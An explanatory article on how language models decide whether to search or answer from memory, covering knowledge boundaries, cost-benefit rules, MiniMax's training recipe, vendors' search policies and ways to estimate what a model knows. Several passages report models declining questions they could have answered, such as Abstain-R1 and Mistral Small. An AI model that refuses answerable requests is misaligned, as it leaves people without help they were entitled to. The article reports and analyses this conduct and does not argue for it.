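# Calibrating when a language model searches and when it answers from memory

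## What does a language model decide when it chooses whether to search?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using billions of numerical parameters that its developers set by training it on text. Training stores a good deal of factual information in these parameters, and what the model can state from them alone is called its parametric knowledge. Many assistants also have a search tool, which sends a query to a search engine or document index and adds the results to the text the model is working from. For each request, a model with this tool can answer immediately or search first, and this choice is called its search decision.

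A language model "decides" to search by generating a particular token or tag, the tool-invocation token. The surrounding software detects it, runs the query and inserts the results, and the model continues from there. If the model generates ordinary answer text instead, no search happens. Training can therefore shift this decision as it does any other output, by making one continuation more likely than another.

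### Three questions and a boundary

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) opens with two questions. The first is which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. Any capable model can answer this from its parameters (the Arms Trade Treaty), because it is textbook knowledge. The second is which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November 2025. A model needs to look this up, because the answer is in a single day's market report, published after the tested models were trained. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder case: who will be president of the United States in 2075? No page has the answer, but a search engine will still return pages, and some of them may look relevant.

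A model's knowledge boundary is the division between questions it answers reliably from parametric knowledge and those it does not. The arms question lies inside this boundary, and the other two lie outside it for different reasons. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, formally distinguishes these cases using three nested boundaries. The widest contains everything that people know and can express as a question with an answer. The second contains the knowledge held in one model's parameters, and the third contains the part of that knowledge the model demonstrably gets right. The metal price is inside the first boundary but outside the second. The 2075 president is outside all three, so no search engine can find the answer.

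The boundary is also blurred because, under the survey's definitions, it depends partly on how a question is worded and partly on the threshold the researcher picks. The survey represents a piece of knowledge as a set of question-and-answer pairs that word the same fact differently. A model knows the fact securely if it gives the right answer a probability above the threshold for every wording tested. If it succeeds on one wording and fails on another, the survey classes the fact as known but sensitive to the prompt.

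### Four outcomes, and a fifth

Setting what a question needed against what the model did gives four cases.

| | The model searched | The model answered from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Search needed | Useful search | Under-search |
| Search not needed | Over-search | Sound direct answer |

Over-search is searching when the results do not improve the answer. It takes time and money, and it can introduce misleading text. Under-search is answering from memory when a search would have improved the answer, and it tends to produce fluent but unsupported statements.

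In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) filled in this table for two versions of one small model, using factual questions. They counted a search as unnecessary if the model could answer correctly without the tool. Search-R1, a version whose developers had rewarded it for right answers found with a search engine, searched on every question, unnecessarily on 27.6% of them. A version trained without any tool never searched, and it lacked the answer to 72.4%. Always searching was still more accurate, with 39.4% of answers matching the reference, compared with 27.6% for never searching.

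Search-R1 needed a search on 72.4% of the questions but answered only 39.4% of all the questions correctly. So on at least 33% of them, it needed a search, made one and still got the answer wrong. Lin and colleagues label these searches as necessary, but by the stricter test of whether the search improved the answer, they were also wasted.

A question that depends on several facts may need several searches, and the same errors recur at each step. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether two small search models could answer their own search queries from memory. R1-Searcher could have skipped 20.2% of its search steps and Search-R1 27.7%. In steps without a search, R1-Searcher stated something wrong 63% of the time and Search-R1 34%. So a model can search both too much and too little, and the number of searches is a poor measure of how well it decides. *SAAS* (2026)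 counts over-search separately for questions that needed no search and for redundant steps within a question.

The table leaves out abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer, for example by saying that the answer is unknown. Abstention is the right response to the 2075 question, but a search tool can make it less likely. Xie and colleagues gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones included questions about the future, questions with a false premise (how many eggs do tigers lay?) and questions missing essential information (what is the capital of Georgia?). With search, average accuracy on the answerable half rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models properly declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%.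 Changes among the other eight ranged from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 5.9, so the harm looks real but modest for most models.

A model can also decline a question that a search would have answered. Pathirage and Srijomkwan gave several commercial models their vendors' search tools and asked them 200 questions about two days' news. Mistral Small searched on 39 of the 191 questions with valid results and answered 38 of those correctly. It declined 90 of the 152 on which it did not search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions, and on only 2 of 200 questions about well-known facts. Mistral Small's prompt told it to search only for current or obscure information, which may partly explain why it searched so little, though Grok 4 Fast received the same sentence. GPT-5 mini also searched more often when a news question contained a date or a word like "recent"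 (98%, compared with 82% for the rest).

Training a model to abstain more can also lower its score. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that accepts answers both from retrieved documents and from memory, tested Abstain-R1, a model whose developers rewarded it for abstaining when it could not answer. It scored 44.9%, below the 49.1% of the model it was trained from, largely because it declined questions that other models answered correctly.

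### When a search is worth its cost

A simple rule covers the choice between searching and answering. Let *p* be the chance that the answer from memory is right, and *s* the chance of being right after searching. Let *c* be the cost of a search, in money and delay, as a fraction of what a right answer is worth. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, answering from memory is worth *p* on average, and searching is worth *s* − *c*. Searching is the better choice when

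*s* − *p* > *c*.

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to tools in general, so a call makes sense only when its expected gain exceeds its cost. *ToolGate* (2026) calls this a value-of-information problem and credits the idea to Howard (1966). The following results for the three kinds of question use *c* = 0.05 and invented but plausible probabilities.

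| Question | *p* | *s* | *s* − *p* | Worth of answering | Worth of searching | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.85 | Answer from memory |
| Recent event | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.75 | Search |
| Question no page answers | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.07 | Do not search |

In the first row, searching makes the answer worse even ignoring the resources it uses, because retrieved pages can mislead a model that was already right. In the second row, the 0.30 allows for guessing, since there are few precious metals to choose from. A guess at the president in 2075 would have a chance of being right far below 0.10, but the result of the comparison would be the same.

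The third row matters most for training. The model almost certainly does not know the answer, but it still should not search, because searching would barely improve its chances. Not knowing is therefore not a sufficient reason to search. Wu, Lee and colleagues distinguish need from utility. Need is whether the model falls short on its own, and it depends only on the model and the question. Utility is how much the tool would change the result, which also depends on what the search returns and how well the model uses it. Need limits utility. Since *s* cannot exceed 1, the gain cannot exceed 1 − *p*, so a model with a 97% chance of being right without searching can gain at most 0.03. If the gain must exceed 0.05 to justify a search, that model should not search, however good the search engine is.

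Both halves of the distinction appear in their data. They asked the open model GPT-OSS-120B to describe 500 entities from real chat logs, once without a search tool and once with a required search, and scored each answer for factual accuracy. Searching improved 44% of the answers about the 350 entities the model had described poorly or only fairly by itself, and worsened 32% of the answers about the 150 it had described well. A policy of searching only when the model falls short would have avoided making those good answers worse, but more than half of its searches would not have improved the answer.

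On the same task, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it always searched and 0.85 when it chose for itself. Taking the better of the answers with and without search for every entity would have scored 0.94, with searches on 39% of entities. A score of 0.94 is unreachable in practice because it requires seeing both answers before choosing, and because answers vary, picking the better one also rewards luck. Still, always searching scored barely higher than never searching, so any available improvement must come from choosing well when to search. This is hard to learn from experience because, as *ToolGate* points out, a single run shows the result with the search or without it, but not both.

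When wrong answers are penalized, a model can sometimes do better by declining to answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses *k*, and declining scores 0. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) gives the expected score for answering as *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the answer is right. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). With *k* = 4, the value used in that paper, a model should be at least 80% sure before it answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives the same kind of threshold and observes that most benchmarks set the penalty at zero. Under such grading, a guess always does at least as well as "I don't know", so tuning a model for these benchmarks gives it no incentive to decline.

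By the same reasoning, searching and then answering is worth *s* − *k*(1 − *s*) − *c*. With *k* = 1, answering the question about the well-known fact is worth 0.90 from memory and 0.75 after a search. Answering the one about the recent event is worth −0.40 from memory and 0.55 after a search. Answering the question that no page answers is worth −0.80 from memory and −0.81 after a search, so declining, which is worth 0, is better than either.

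Whether a model should search depends partly on what it does when the results are useless. Under a heavier penalty, *k* = 4, searching for the recent event and then answering regardless is worth −0.05, slightly less than declining outright. If the model can tell when a search has failed and declines in those cases, the value rises to 0.75.

### How training changes the decision

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a large body of text, which gives it most of the knowledge stored in its parameters. Later training stages shape how the model uses that knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these stages, describes the main methods.

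Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce chosen example responses, token by token. For the search decision, some examples contain a search and others answer directly. The model learns which kinds of request are followed by a search, but only as precisely as the examples distinguish them.

A reward model rates responses for training, usually with a single number. In the classic form, people compare pairs of responses to the same request, and developers train a language model to predict which response people preferred. Developers can then use its ratings as the signal for reinforcement learning, or to discard weak responses before fine-tuning, which is called reward-model filtering.

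In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a reward model or an automatic check against a known answer scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody has to label in advance which questions are worth searching for. But a reward for correctness alone doesn't include *c*, so it doesn't discourage searches that leave the answer unchanged.

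A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including any searches, sampled from the model during training. Lin and colleagues, for instance, sample one group of rollouts per question with the search tool and another without it, and give each rollout a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. The reward applies to the whole attempt, so if a rollout with three searches ends in a right answer, the reward does not show which of the three helped.

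### From fixed retrieval to a choice

Early systems did not choose whether to search. In retrieval-augmented generation, named in a 2020 paper, a separate program fetched passages for every question and gave them to the model before it wrote anything. *ModalSearcher* (2026) describes this fixed sequence as hard to adapt to long, open-ended tasks. In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT learned to browse by imitating people. In 2023, Toolformer learned when to call tools by training on text with tool calls written into it, and Self-RAG learned to generate special tokens that signalled when to retrieve. By 2025, Search-R1 and similar projects were using reinforcement learning to teach models when to search and what to search for. Commercial assistants now routinely choose whether to search, but they differ widely in how often they do. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee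 and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to several assistants through their developers' APIs and found that GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

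## How do deployed assistants draw the line between searching and answering?

Developers' choices explain much of the variation in how often assistants search. Developers can use training, the search tool's settings, or a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives at the start of a conversation) to influence when a model searches. Large commercial developers mostly publish their settings and some of their instructions. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a technical report, also explains how the Chinese company MiniMax trained its language model to search in Hailuo AI, its consumer assistant.

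### How MiniMax trained its model to search

MiniMax studied conversations with users and found that search could fill gaps in the model's knowledge. It also expected search to do some harm, and aimed to gain as much as possible from searching "while minimizing additional performance degradation". Most of its reasons for the individual steps concern avoiding that harm.

Before building the training data, MiniMax defined which kinds of request should lead to a search, including those that need precise details, specialist knowledge or recent information. These made up about 30–40% of user queries. Defining them in advance limits searching on the remaining requests, where it would help little. MiniMax does not report how often the finished model searches, so the actual rate may differ from 30–40%.

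MiniMax's model generates its tool calls directly, without first planning a series of steps or writing out its reasoning as some systems do. MiniMax avoided both because they add complexity and might disrupt the natural flow of a conversation. A likely drawback is that the model must decide whether to search or answer before it has worked through, in text, what it knows about the question.

MiniMax built a supervised fine-tuning dataset with examples of both searching and not searching across many domains. It kept the distribution of unrelated features, such as conversation length, uniform across the data, which it said was to prevent overfitting. If most of the search examples were single questions and most of the others were long conversations, a model could learn to decide by counting turns, and it might then fail to search for today's weather late in a long conversation. Covering many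 domains guards against a similar shortcut. If every sports example contained a search, the model could learn to search whenever a user mentioned sports, even for a question about the rules of tennis.

MiniMax then checked the response in each example with a suitable reward model, because it was concerned that poor examples could damage the language model's fundamental capabilities. A weak answer would still teach the model to write weak answers, even if the decision to search was sound. The reward models rate correctness, truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness. MiniMax describes this step as a check on response quality and does not mention using the reward models to judge whether a search was warranted.

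MiniMax also removed from the search data questions that the model had already mastered, such as general knowledge questions in Chinese, so that the model's decision to search would match the limits of its knowledge. This is the only step that depends on what this particular model knows. In terms of the rule *s* − *p* > *c*, the scope selects requests for which searching is likely to succeed (high *s*), and this step removes those that the model can already answer well enough from memory (high *p*).

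The questions removed in this step depend on what the model knows. The model scored 67.4 on C-SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions about Chinese culture, the best result among the eight models that MiniMax compared. On SimpleQA, the test from which C-SimpleQA was adapted, it scored 23.7, well below GPT-4o's 39.0. A developer applying the same step to GPT-4o would have removed different questions.

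A score of 67.4 means the model still fails to answer about a third of such questions correctly, so removing Chinese knowledge questions as a category would discard many that require a search. MiniMax does not explain how it decided which questions the model had mastered, or whether it removed them one by one or by subject. It also does not say whether it put the removed questions back into the dataset with direct answers, which would train the model not to search, whereas removal alone would not.

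### What the rise from 58% to 71.5% measures

*MiniMax-01* reports a rise from 58% to 71.5% on MiniMax's end-to-end evaluation for Hailuo AI, as assessed by human evaluation experts. An end-to-end evaluation scores the final answer, regardless of the steps that led to it. MiniMax calls the test out-of-domain, which usually means that its requests differ in kind from the training examples. It also presents the result as an improvement in user experience, although the judges were experts, not ordinary users.

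In the appendix's one scored example, a user asks why NaVi beat FaZe in the "2022 major", a tournament final between two professional teams in the video game Counter-Strike. FaZe won that final. Without search, the model accepted the false premise and explained a 2–0 victory for NaVi, giving map scores, a performance rating of 1.47 for NaVi's star player and remarks on each team's tactics. With search, it corrected the user and described FaZe's 2–0 win. MiniMax marked the first answer with a cross and the second with a tick.

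The wrong answer shares several details with the right one, including the host city, the 2–0 margin and a map that ended 19–16. The model's training evidently covered the match in some detail, but the model still accepted the user's false premise about who won. The final took place in May 2022, well before MiniMax released the model, so recency does not explain the error. Searching worked well here, but one success is little evidence of how Hailuo AI handles false premises in general, especially as Xie and colleagues found that search can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. MiniMax also gives no example in which the model rightly answers without a search.

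The labels "No-Search" and "Search" suggest that the model scored 58% without the tool and 71.5% with it. If so, the gain measures the value of having search at all, and it could be large even if the model chose badly when to use it. Lin and colleagues found a similar gain of 11.8 points between a version of their model that never searched and one that always did, although their models and questions were very different from MiniMax's. The natural comparison would be a version of Hailuo AI that always searched, but MiniMax does not report one.

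The choice of test requests greatly affects how much searching must improve answers to produce an overall gain of 13.5 points. If the requests resembled ordinary traffic, the model searched on 30–40% of them, and its other answers stayed equally good, the requests it searched for would need to gain 34–45 points. That is a large gain, though possible for questions the model usually gets wrong. If nearly all the test requests needed a search, a gain of about 14 points on those requests would be enough.

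MiniMax doesn't report a sample size or a scoring rubric. If the percentages are shares of acceptable answers and the experts judged 100 separate requests per condition, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points, almost as large as the gain. With 1,000 requests per condition, it would be about 4 points.

MiniMax also does not report separate tests of each ingredient, such as training a model without the matching on conversation length or without the reward-model check, or how often the search decisions were right. It publishes in-house scores for the finished model, including 81.3 for creative writing and 90.2 for coding, but gives no scores from before and after the search training on tasks that need no search, which it aimed to protect. Outside readers therefore cannot tell how much of the 13.5 points came from each ingredient, or whether the recipe protected those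 tasks. MiniMax declined to compare Hailuo AI with other assistants on this test because it did not know whether they had similar search tools.

### The conditions other developers publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google explain in their search tool guides when their models search, but not how they trained the models to decide. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for programmers who use Claude, lists the most conditions. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a help page for users, gives only one. Google also gives one for its Gemini models, as a step in the model's workflow. The table compares these conditions with MiniMax's scope.

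| Assistant or model | Stated reasons to search | Stated reasons to answer directly |
|---|---|---|
| Hailuo AI | The request needs precision, specialist knowledge or recent information | The model already masters the question |
| Claude | The request depends on information that is current, changing or outside the training data, or the user asks for a search | The request concerns established facts, science fundamentals or coding concepts, creative writing, text already in the conversation, or small talk |
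| ChatGPT | The question would benefit from current information | None given |
| Gemini | Google Search could improve the response | None given |

Google's condition is the closest to the rule *s* − *p* > *c*, though it leaves out *c*. It is also the hardest to check, because outsiders can't see *p* or *s*. The conditions for Claude and ChatGPT mostly concern the type of question. This makes it easier for users to predict whether the assistant will search, but the type of question is only a rough guide to what a particular model knows. Anthropic also mentions information outside the training data, which varies from model to model, but its examples are still types of question, such as recent news, current prices and facts about companies or people that may have changed.

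These conditions differ in how they apply to the Counter-Strike question. It asks for a precise detail in a specialist field, so it fits MiniMax's scope. OpenAI's only stated condition is a need for current information, which the question doesn't obviously have because the result of the match will never change. Under Anthropic's list, the decision would depend on whether a four-year-old result in competitive gaming counts as an established fact.

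Anthropic's own sample output does not fit its list well. Asked when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, the model searches the web and cites Wikipedia, although a birth date does not change. The sample is meant to show programmers the format of a response, so it is weak evidence of how Claude normally behaves. This one lookup involved 6,039 input tokens. Anthropic charges one cent per search and bills the results as input tokens, which it counts again in later turns, so an unnecessary search early in a long conversation keeps adding to the bill.

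### Settings that move or remove the choice

Programmers can change how readily a model searches without retraining it. Anthropic lets them write a system prompt that makes Claude search more readily or prefer direct answers, and they can cap the number of searches in a turn. According to Anthropic, questions about a single fact typically take one to three searches, while research comparing several things can take ten or more. A low cap can therefore leave the model with too few searches for harder questions, even when it correctly decides to search.

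In OpenAI's Responses API, an interface for programmers, the model decides whether to search. In the Chat Completions API, which OpenAI keeps for existing search products, a specialized search model always searches the web before it responds, even to a greeting.

People who use ChatGPT directly can start a search manually, and they can sometimes ask for an existing answer to be redone with web results. Both options let users correct a failure to search, but only if they doubt the answer. In workplace accounts, OpenAI lets administrators switch web search off for particular roles. If any of a person's roles has search switched off, the model can't search for that person, even if another role allows it or the model judges that a search is needed.

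When Google introduced its search tool for the Gemini API in 2024, it included a feature called dynamic retrieval, which let programmers adjust how readily the model searched. Google observed that not every query needs support from search results, which add cost and delay. Dynamic retrieval gave each prompt a prediction score and compared it with a threshold that the programmer set. A prompt that scored below the threshold could still get an answer, but without support from Google Search, so lowering the threshold produced more searches. Google advised programmers to choose a threshold by collecting a representative set of queries, sorting them by score and seeing where a sensible cut-off fell.

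The threshold made the trade-off between cost and accuracy explicit, and two businesses could set it differently for the same model. But it worked only as well as the score predicted the benefit of a search. In the newer workflow, Gemini decides whether to search. Programmers no longer have to choose a threshold, but they lose a direct way to adjust how readily the model searches.

### Rules in system prompts

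System prompts contain more specific rules than the public guides. In 2025 Anthropic published one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose reliable knowledge ended that January. It instructed the model to search for current news without asking permission and to be especially careful to search when a question concerned a death, an election, an appointment or a major incident. Such events can make a correct answer false overnight. A model's parameters contain no record of events after its training, so it may be just as confident in the name of an official who has since left office. The prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the same cutoff, instead told the model to give its latest information, warn that things might have changed and mention that the user could turn on web search.

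Less of this is public for current models. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of each model's core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions used when search is on, which are the most likely to contain detailed rules about searching.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, has a strict rule about over-the-counter medicines for children. If search is available, Claude should find the product's label and confirm it against an official copy. If Claude cannot search or cannot find the label, it should not give a dose from memory and should refer the person to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. The rule applies only when the person says the medicine is for a child, and it does not cover health professionals asking for work.

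Anthropic bases the medicine rule on the harm a wrong answer could do, since a small error can seriously hurt an infant or toddler. In the scoring scheme where a wrong answer loses *k* points, a penalty of 19 would require a model to be 95% sure before answering. The medicine rule is stricter because it forbids answering from memory however sure the model is. It also specifies what to do after a failed search, which the general conditions for Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini do not.

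Under the same prompt, Claude should tell the user when it is not certain that something it recalls is true and relevant, and suggest enabling web search. This rule is closer to the idea of a knowledge boundary than a list of topics is, but it relies on the model to recognize when it is unsure. This version of the prompt is for chats without search, so the user decides whether to search.

Sometimes a developer needs the model not to rely on what a search finds. In July 2025 xAI changed the published prompt for Grok 4 to fix what Willison (2025) calls the "Hitler surname problem", in which the model gave "Hitler" as its surname. xAI's new instruction was to rely on Grok's own knowledge for questions about its identity, behavior or preferences, because third-party sources on the web and the social network X could not be trusted. Grok has no surname, so no page could supply the right answer,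 as with the question about the president in 2075.

### How often a model follows the rules

Developers seldom publish measurements of how often their models search when they should. One exception is Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), which reports results for questions about that year's US midterm elections. Anthropic wrote more than 200 prompts about candidates, voting procedures, polls, dates and important races, then worded each in three ways, for over 600 in total. Claude Opus 4.7 searched on 92% of the 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 95%.

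Testing several wordings is useful because a model may search for one phrasing of a question and answer another from memory. But Anthropic measured only whether a model searched, not whether the results were good or the final answers correct. Some missed searches may not have been mistakes, since some voting procedures change little from one election to the next.

A high search rate on election questions is also weaker evidence that a model can tell when to search if it searches for most prompts anyway. Amani and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 searched for 82.5% of general user prompts, compared with 95% of the election questions. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts and perhaps different settings. To show that Claude can tell which election questions need a search, Anthropic would also have to report how often Claude searches for ones that don't, such as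 who won the presidency in 1980.

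## How can one measure what a model already knows?

MiniMax did not publish how it identified the questions its model had already mastered, but several research groups have published methods for doing this. The most direct method is to ask the model a question several times with search switched off and count the right answers. This requires a reference answer for every question, so it works for building training data. On a live request, where no reference answer is available, a system can use only indirect signs, such as how much the model's answers vary.

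### Counting right answers

A model's closed-book solve rate on a question is the share of its sampled answers that are correct when it has no search tool. The researcher chooses a threshold and labels the question as known if the solve rate reaches it. Lin and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 in AdaSearch, their method for training a model to decide when to search. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), which trains models to decline questions outside their knowledge, uses the simplest version, in which the model answers each question once and the question is labeled as known if that answer is correct.

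The cost is *K* answers per question. Eight answers to each of 10,000 questions come to 80,000, although none of them needs a search.

A program usually grades the answers, and its rules affect the result. Exact match accepts only answers identical to the reference, apart from details such as capital letters, so it would reject "the physicist Wilhelm Röntgen" if the reference were "Wilhelm Röntgen". Lin and colleagues therefore label questions with a looser test, which accepts any answer that contains the reference. This test can accept wrong answers. If the reference were "Iran", "Tirana" would pass because it contains the letters "iran".

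The measured solve rate also varies by chance. If *p* is the model's true probability of answering correctly on one attempt, the standard error of the solve rate over *K* attempts is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*). For *p* = 0.3 and eight attempts, this is 0.16, so a measured rate from 0.14 to 0.46 would be unsurprising. Halving the standard error takes four times as many attempts.

The rule for turning counts into labels can matter even more. If a model gets a question right 30% of the time, the chance that all eight attempts fail is 0.7⁸, or about 0.06. The question therefore has a 0.94 chance of being labelled known if the rule requires at least one right answer, but only a 0.19 chance if it requires at least four. The table gives the chance of a "known" label for other questions.

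| Chance of a right answer per attempt | Rule: 1 of 1 | Rule: at least 1 of 8 | Rule: at least 4 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 | under 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | over 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | over 0.99 | 0.94 |

The one-in-eight rule tests whether the model can produce the answer, and the four-in-eight rule tests whether it usually does. A user normally gets only one answer, so the four-in-eight rule is better suited to deciding whether to search. If a model learned to answer from memory a question it gets right 30% of the time, it would be wrong 70% of the time.

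Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, use the one-in-eight rule in a training method called AKBE. To check whether lucky guesses dominated the labels, they counted the right answers to each question that passed. These questions averaged 5.0 right answers out of 8 early in training and 5.2 late. Only 18.1% passed with a single right answer early on, and 16.7% later.

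The check is reassuring about the worst cases, but the choice of rule greatly affects which questions count as "known". If the rule had required at least four right answers out of eight, 36.6% of the "known" questions would have failed early in training and 32.9% late in training. The averages are also higher than the model's average over all questions because they leave out every question with no right answers.

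A model can answer correctly several times by guessing when a question has few possible answers. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding the date at which a model's knowledge ends, gives the example of a tennis semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula. A model that knows nothing about the match can guess the winner half the time. If it guessed afresh on each attempt, it would average four right answers in eight and pass the one-in-eight rule more than 99% of the time. It would pass even the four-in-eight rule 64% of the time, and the result would be wrongly labelled as known. For a question with hundreds of possible answers, four right answers would be strong evidence of knowledge.

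### How many samples, and what threshold?

Lin and colleagues tested how *K* and the threshold affect a model trained on the resulting labels. They scored its choices about when to search with search-decision F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the choices match labels of whether search was needed. Using more samples per question helped slightly. With one sample, a small Qwen model reached an F1 of 52.1 and answered 35.1% of test questions correctly. With their standard setting, which uses more samples, it reached 54.0 and 36.0%.

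Their likely explanation is that the model had already been through reinforcement learning, which tends to concentrate its output on one answer per question, so its chance of being right is often close to 0 or 1. A single attempt mislabels a question with a 95% solve rate 5% of the time, and one with a 60% solve rate 40% of the time. One sample might therefore work less well for a model whose answers vary more. The F1 score is a rough measure, because its labels also come from a single closed-book answer per question.

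The threshold had a larger effect on the scores:

| Solve rate required for "known" | Right answers | Search-decision F1 | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35.8% | 53.8 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 34.1% | 53.8 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 36.0% | 54.0 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 36.2% | 53.2 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 36.8% | 46.2 | 1.21 |

A threshold of 0.9 gives the worst F1 and the best accuracy. F1 falls because the model searches for many questions it could have answered from memory. It answered 68.8% of those questions directly at a threshold of 0.5, but only 41.0% at 0.9. F1 counts each of those searches as an error, regardless of the resources a search uses.

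The rule *s* − *p* > *c* gives a different ranking. If we deduct 0.05 of a right answer for each search, accuracy after the deduction is between 0.306 and 0.309 for every threshold except 0.3, where it is 0.291, so the choice of threshold barely matters. Smaller deductions favor higher thresholds, so no single value is right for every product.

### Signs that need no reference answer

Entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary. If the possible answers have probabilities *P*(*a*), their entropy is −Σ *P*(*a*) log₂ *P*(*a*). Eight identical answers have an entropy of 0 bits. Four different answers given twice each have an entropy of 2 bits, which suggests that the model is guessing.

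Calculating the entropy doesn't require the right answer, so a system can do it on a live request. But entropy can't detect consistent mistakes. If MiniMax's model had named NaVi as the winner of the Counter-Strike final on all eight attempts, the entropy would have been zero even though the answer was wrong. Differences in wording can also make the entropy too high, since "New York" and "New York City" would count as two answers. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers that mean the same thing.

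*Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) compares how many model calls different uncertainty measures need. Entropy over sampled answers takes one call per sample, and semantic entropy adds calls to a second model that compares the answers' meanings. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the tokens of a single answer were, takes only one call.

A system can also calculate entropy from next-token probabilities as the model writes a single answer. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) uses this method, with entropy thresholds such as 40 and 170. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, the entropy of one token cannot exceed 16 bits, so these thresholds must apply to totals over many tokens. A long answer could exceed the threshold partly because of its length.

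Wang and Lu compared entropy with seven other estimates on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. They scored each estimate by averaging the model's accuracy on the answerable questions with its rate of flagging the unanswerable ones. Entropy scored 66.6 to 70.2, and the best alternative on each set scored 61.5 to 63.1. The models they tested were small and are now old, including a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Unanswerable questions are also a limited test for search, because a system that decides when to search needs to recognize questions that the model can't answer but a search engine can.

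*Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) is closer to the practical problem because it used uncertainty estimates to decide when to retrieve documents. These estimates did better than more elaborate methods on questions needing one fact and about as well on questions needing several, with at most two model calls and, on average, fewer than one retrieval per question. Some of the results use whichever estimate worked best on each dataset, which a developer would not know in advance.

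One can also ask the model how sure it is. This takes a few extra tokens, or one more call if the model first answers and then judges the answer. It can work well for models that reason at length. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) found that expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning were the most useful signal in its retrieval detector, and removing them lowered answer quality by 2.8%. At the chosen threshold, 28% of the retrievals the detector triggered were unnecessary, and it missed 19% of the necessary ones (precision 0.72, recall 0.81).

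A model's stated confidence depends heavily on how developers trained it to talk about what it knows. When *LLMLagBench* asked models about events after their knowledge ended, refusal rates ranged from 13% for Gemma 3-4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Wang and Lu's comparison, a method that appears to be stated confidence flagged only 16–30% of the unanswerable questions.

A model's first statement about what it knows can also understate what it can recall. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the question was which African hip hop group made the album *Donker Mag*. With search available, the model wrote that it was not immediately familiar with the album and looked it up. Without search, it named the right group, Die Antwoord, and gave the release date after a few more sentences of reasoning.

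The popularity of a question's subject is a sign that takes much less compute to check. A system can look up, say, how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page without running the model. Mallen and colleagues introduced this idea in 2022 with PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes popularity as a simple trigger for retrieval, which works because models do worse on rarely mentioned subjects.

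Popularity describes the subject and not the particular fact, so it can fail on an obscure question about a famous person. It also gives a subject the same score for every model. MiniMax's model did far better on questions about Chinese culture than on general ones, which a single popularity ranking would not capture. Someone who became famous last month would get a high score even if the model had never encountered the name in training.

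A small proxy model can estimate more closely what the model in use knows. In *Small Models, Big Insights*, Tan, Dou and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model draft an answer for a version ten times larger. A second small model read the question and the draft and predicted whether the large model knew the answer. If so, the large model answered from memory. They reported that drafting and judging added 11–16% to the computation needed for one answer from the large model.

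The method relies on the two models knowing similar things. Of the questions that the small model answered well on one dataset, the large model also answered about 82% well. On the other 18%, trusting the draft would cause under-search. The large model also knows facts that the small one lacks, and on those the proxy would cause over-search. The Llama proxy helped the large Llama model more than it helped a Qwen model of similar size, and Tan and colleagues attribute this difference to the closer match in knowledge between the two Llama models.

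Researchers have also trained classifiers on a model's internal activations to estimate what it knows.

### Why the boundary moves

The results of all these methods can change with the prompt. Lin and colleagues tested a small Qwen model without search on seven sets of questions. It answered 11.4% correctly when they asked for an immediate answer and 19.1% when they asked it to reason step by step. For a small Llama model, reasoning raised accuracy on one set of multi-step questions from 8.8% to 35.2% but lowered it on another from 16.2% to 11.3%, so neither prompt brings out everything a model knows.

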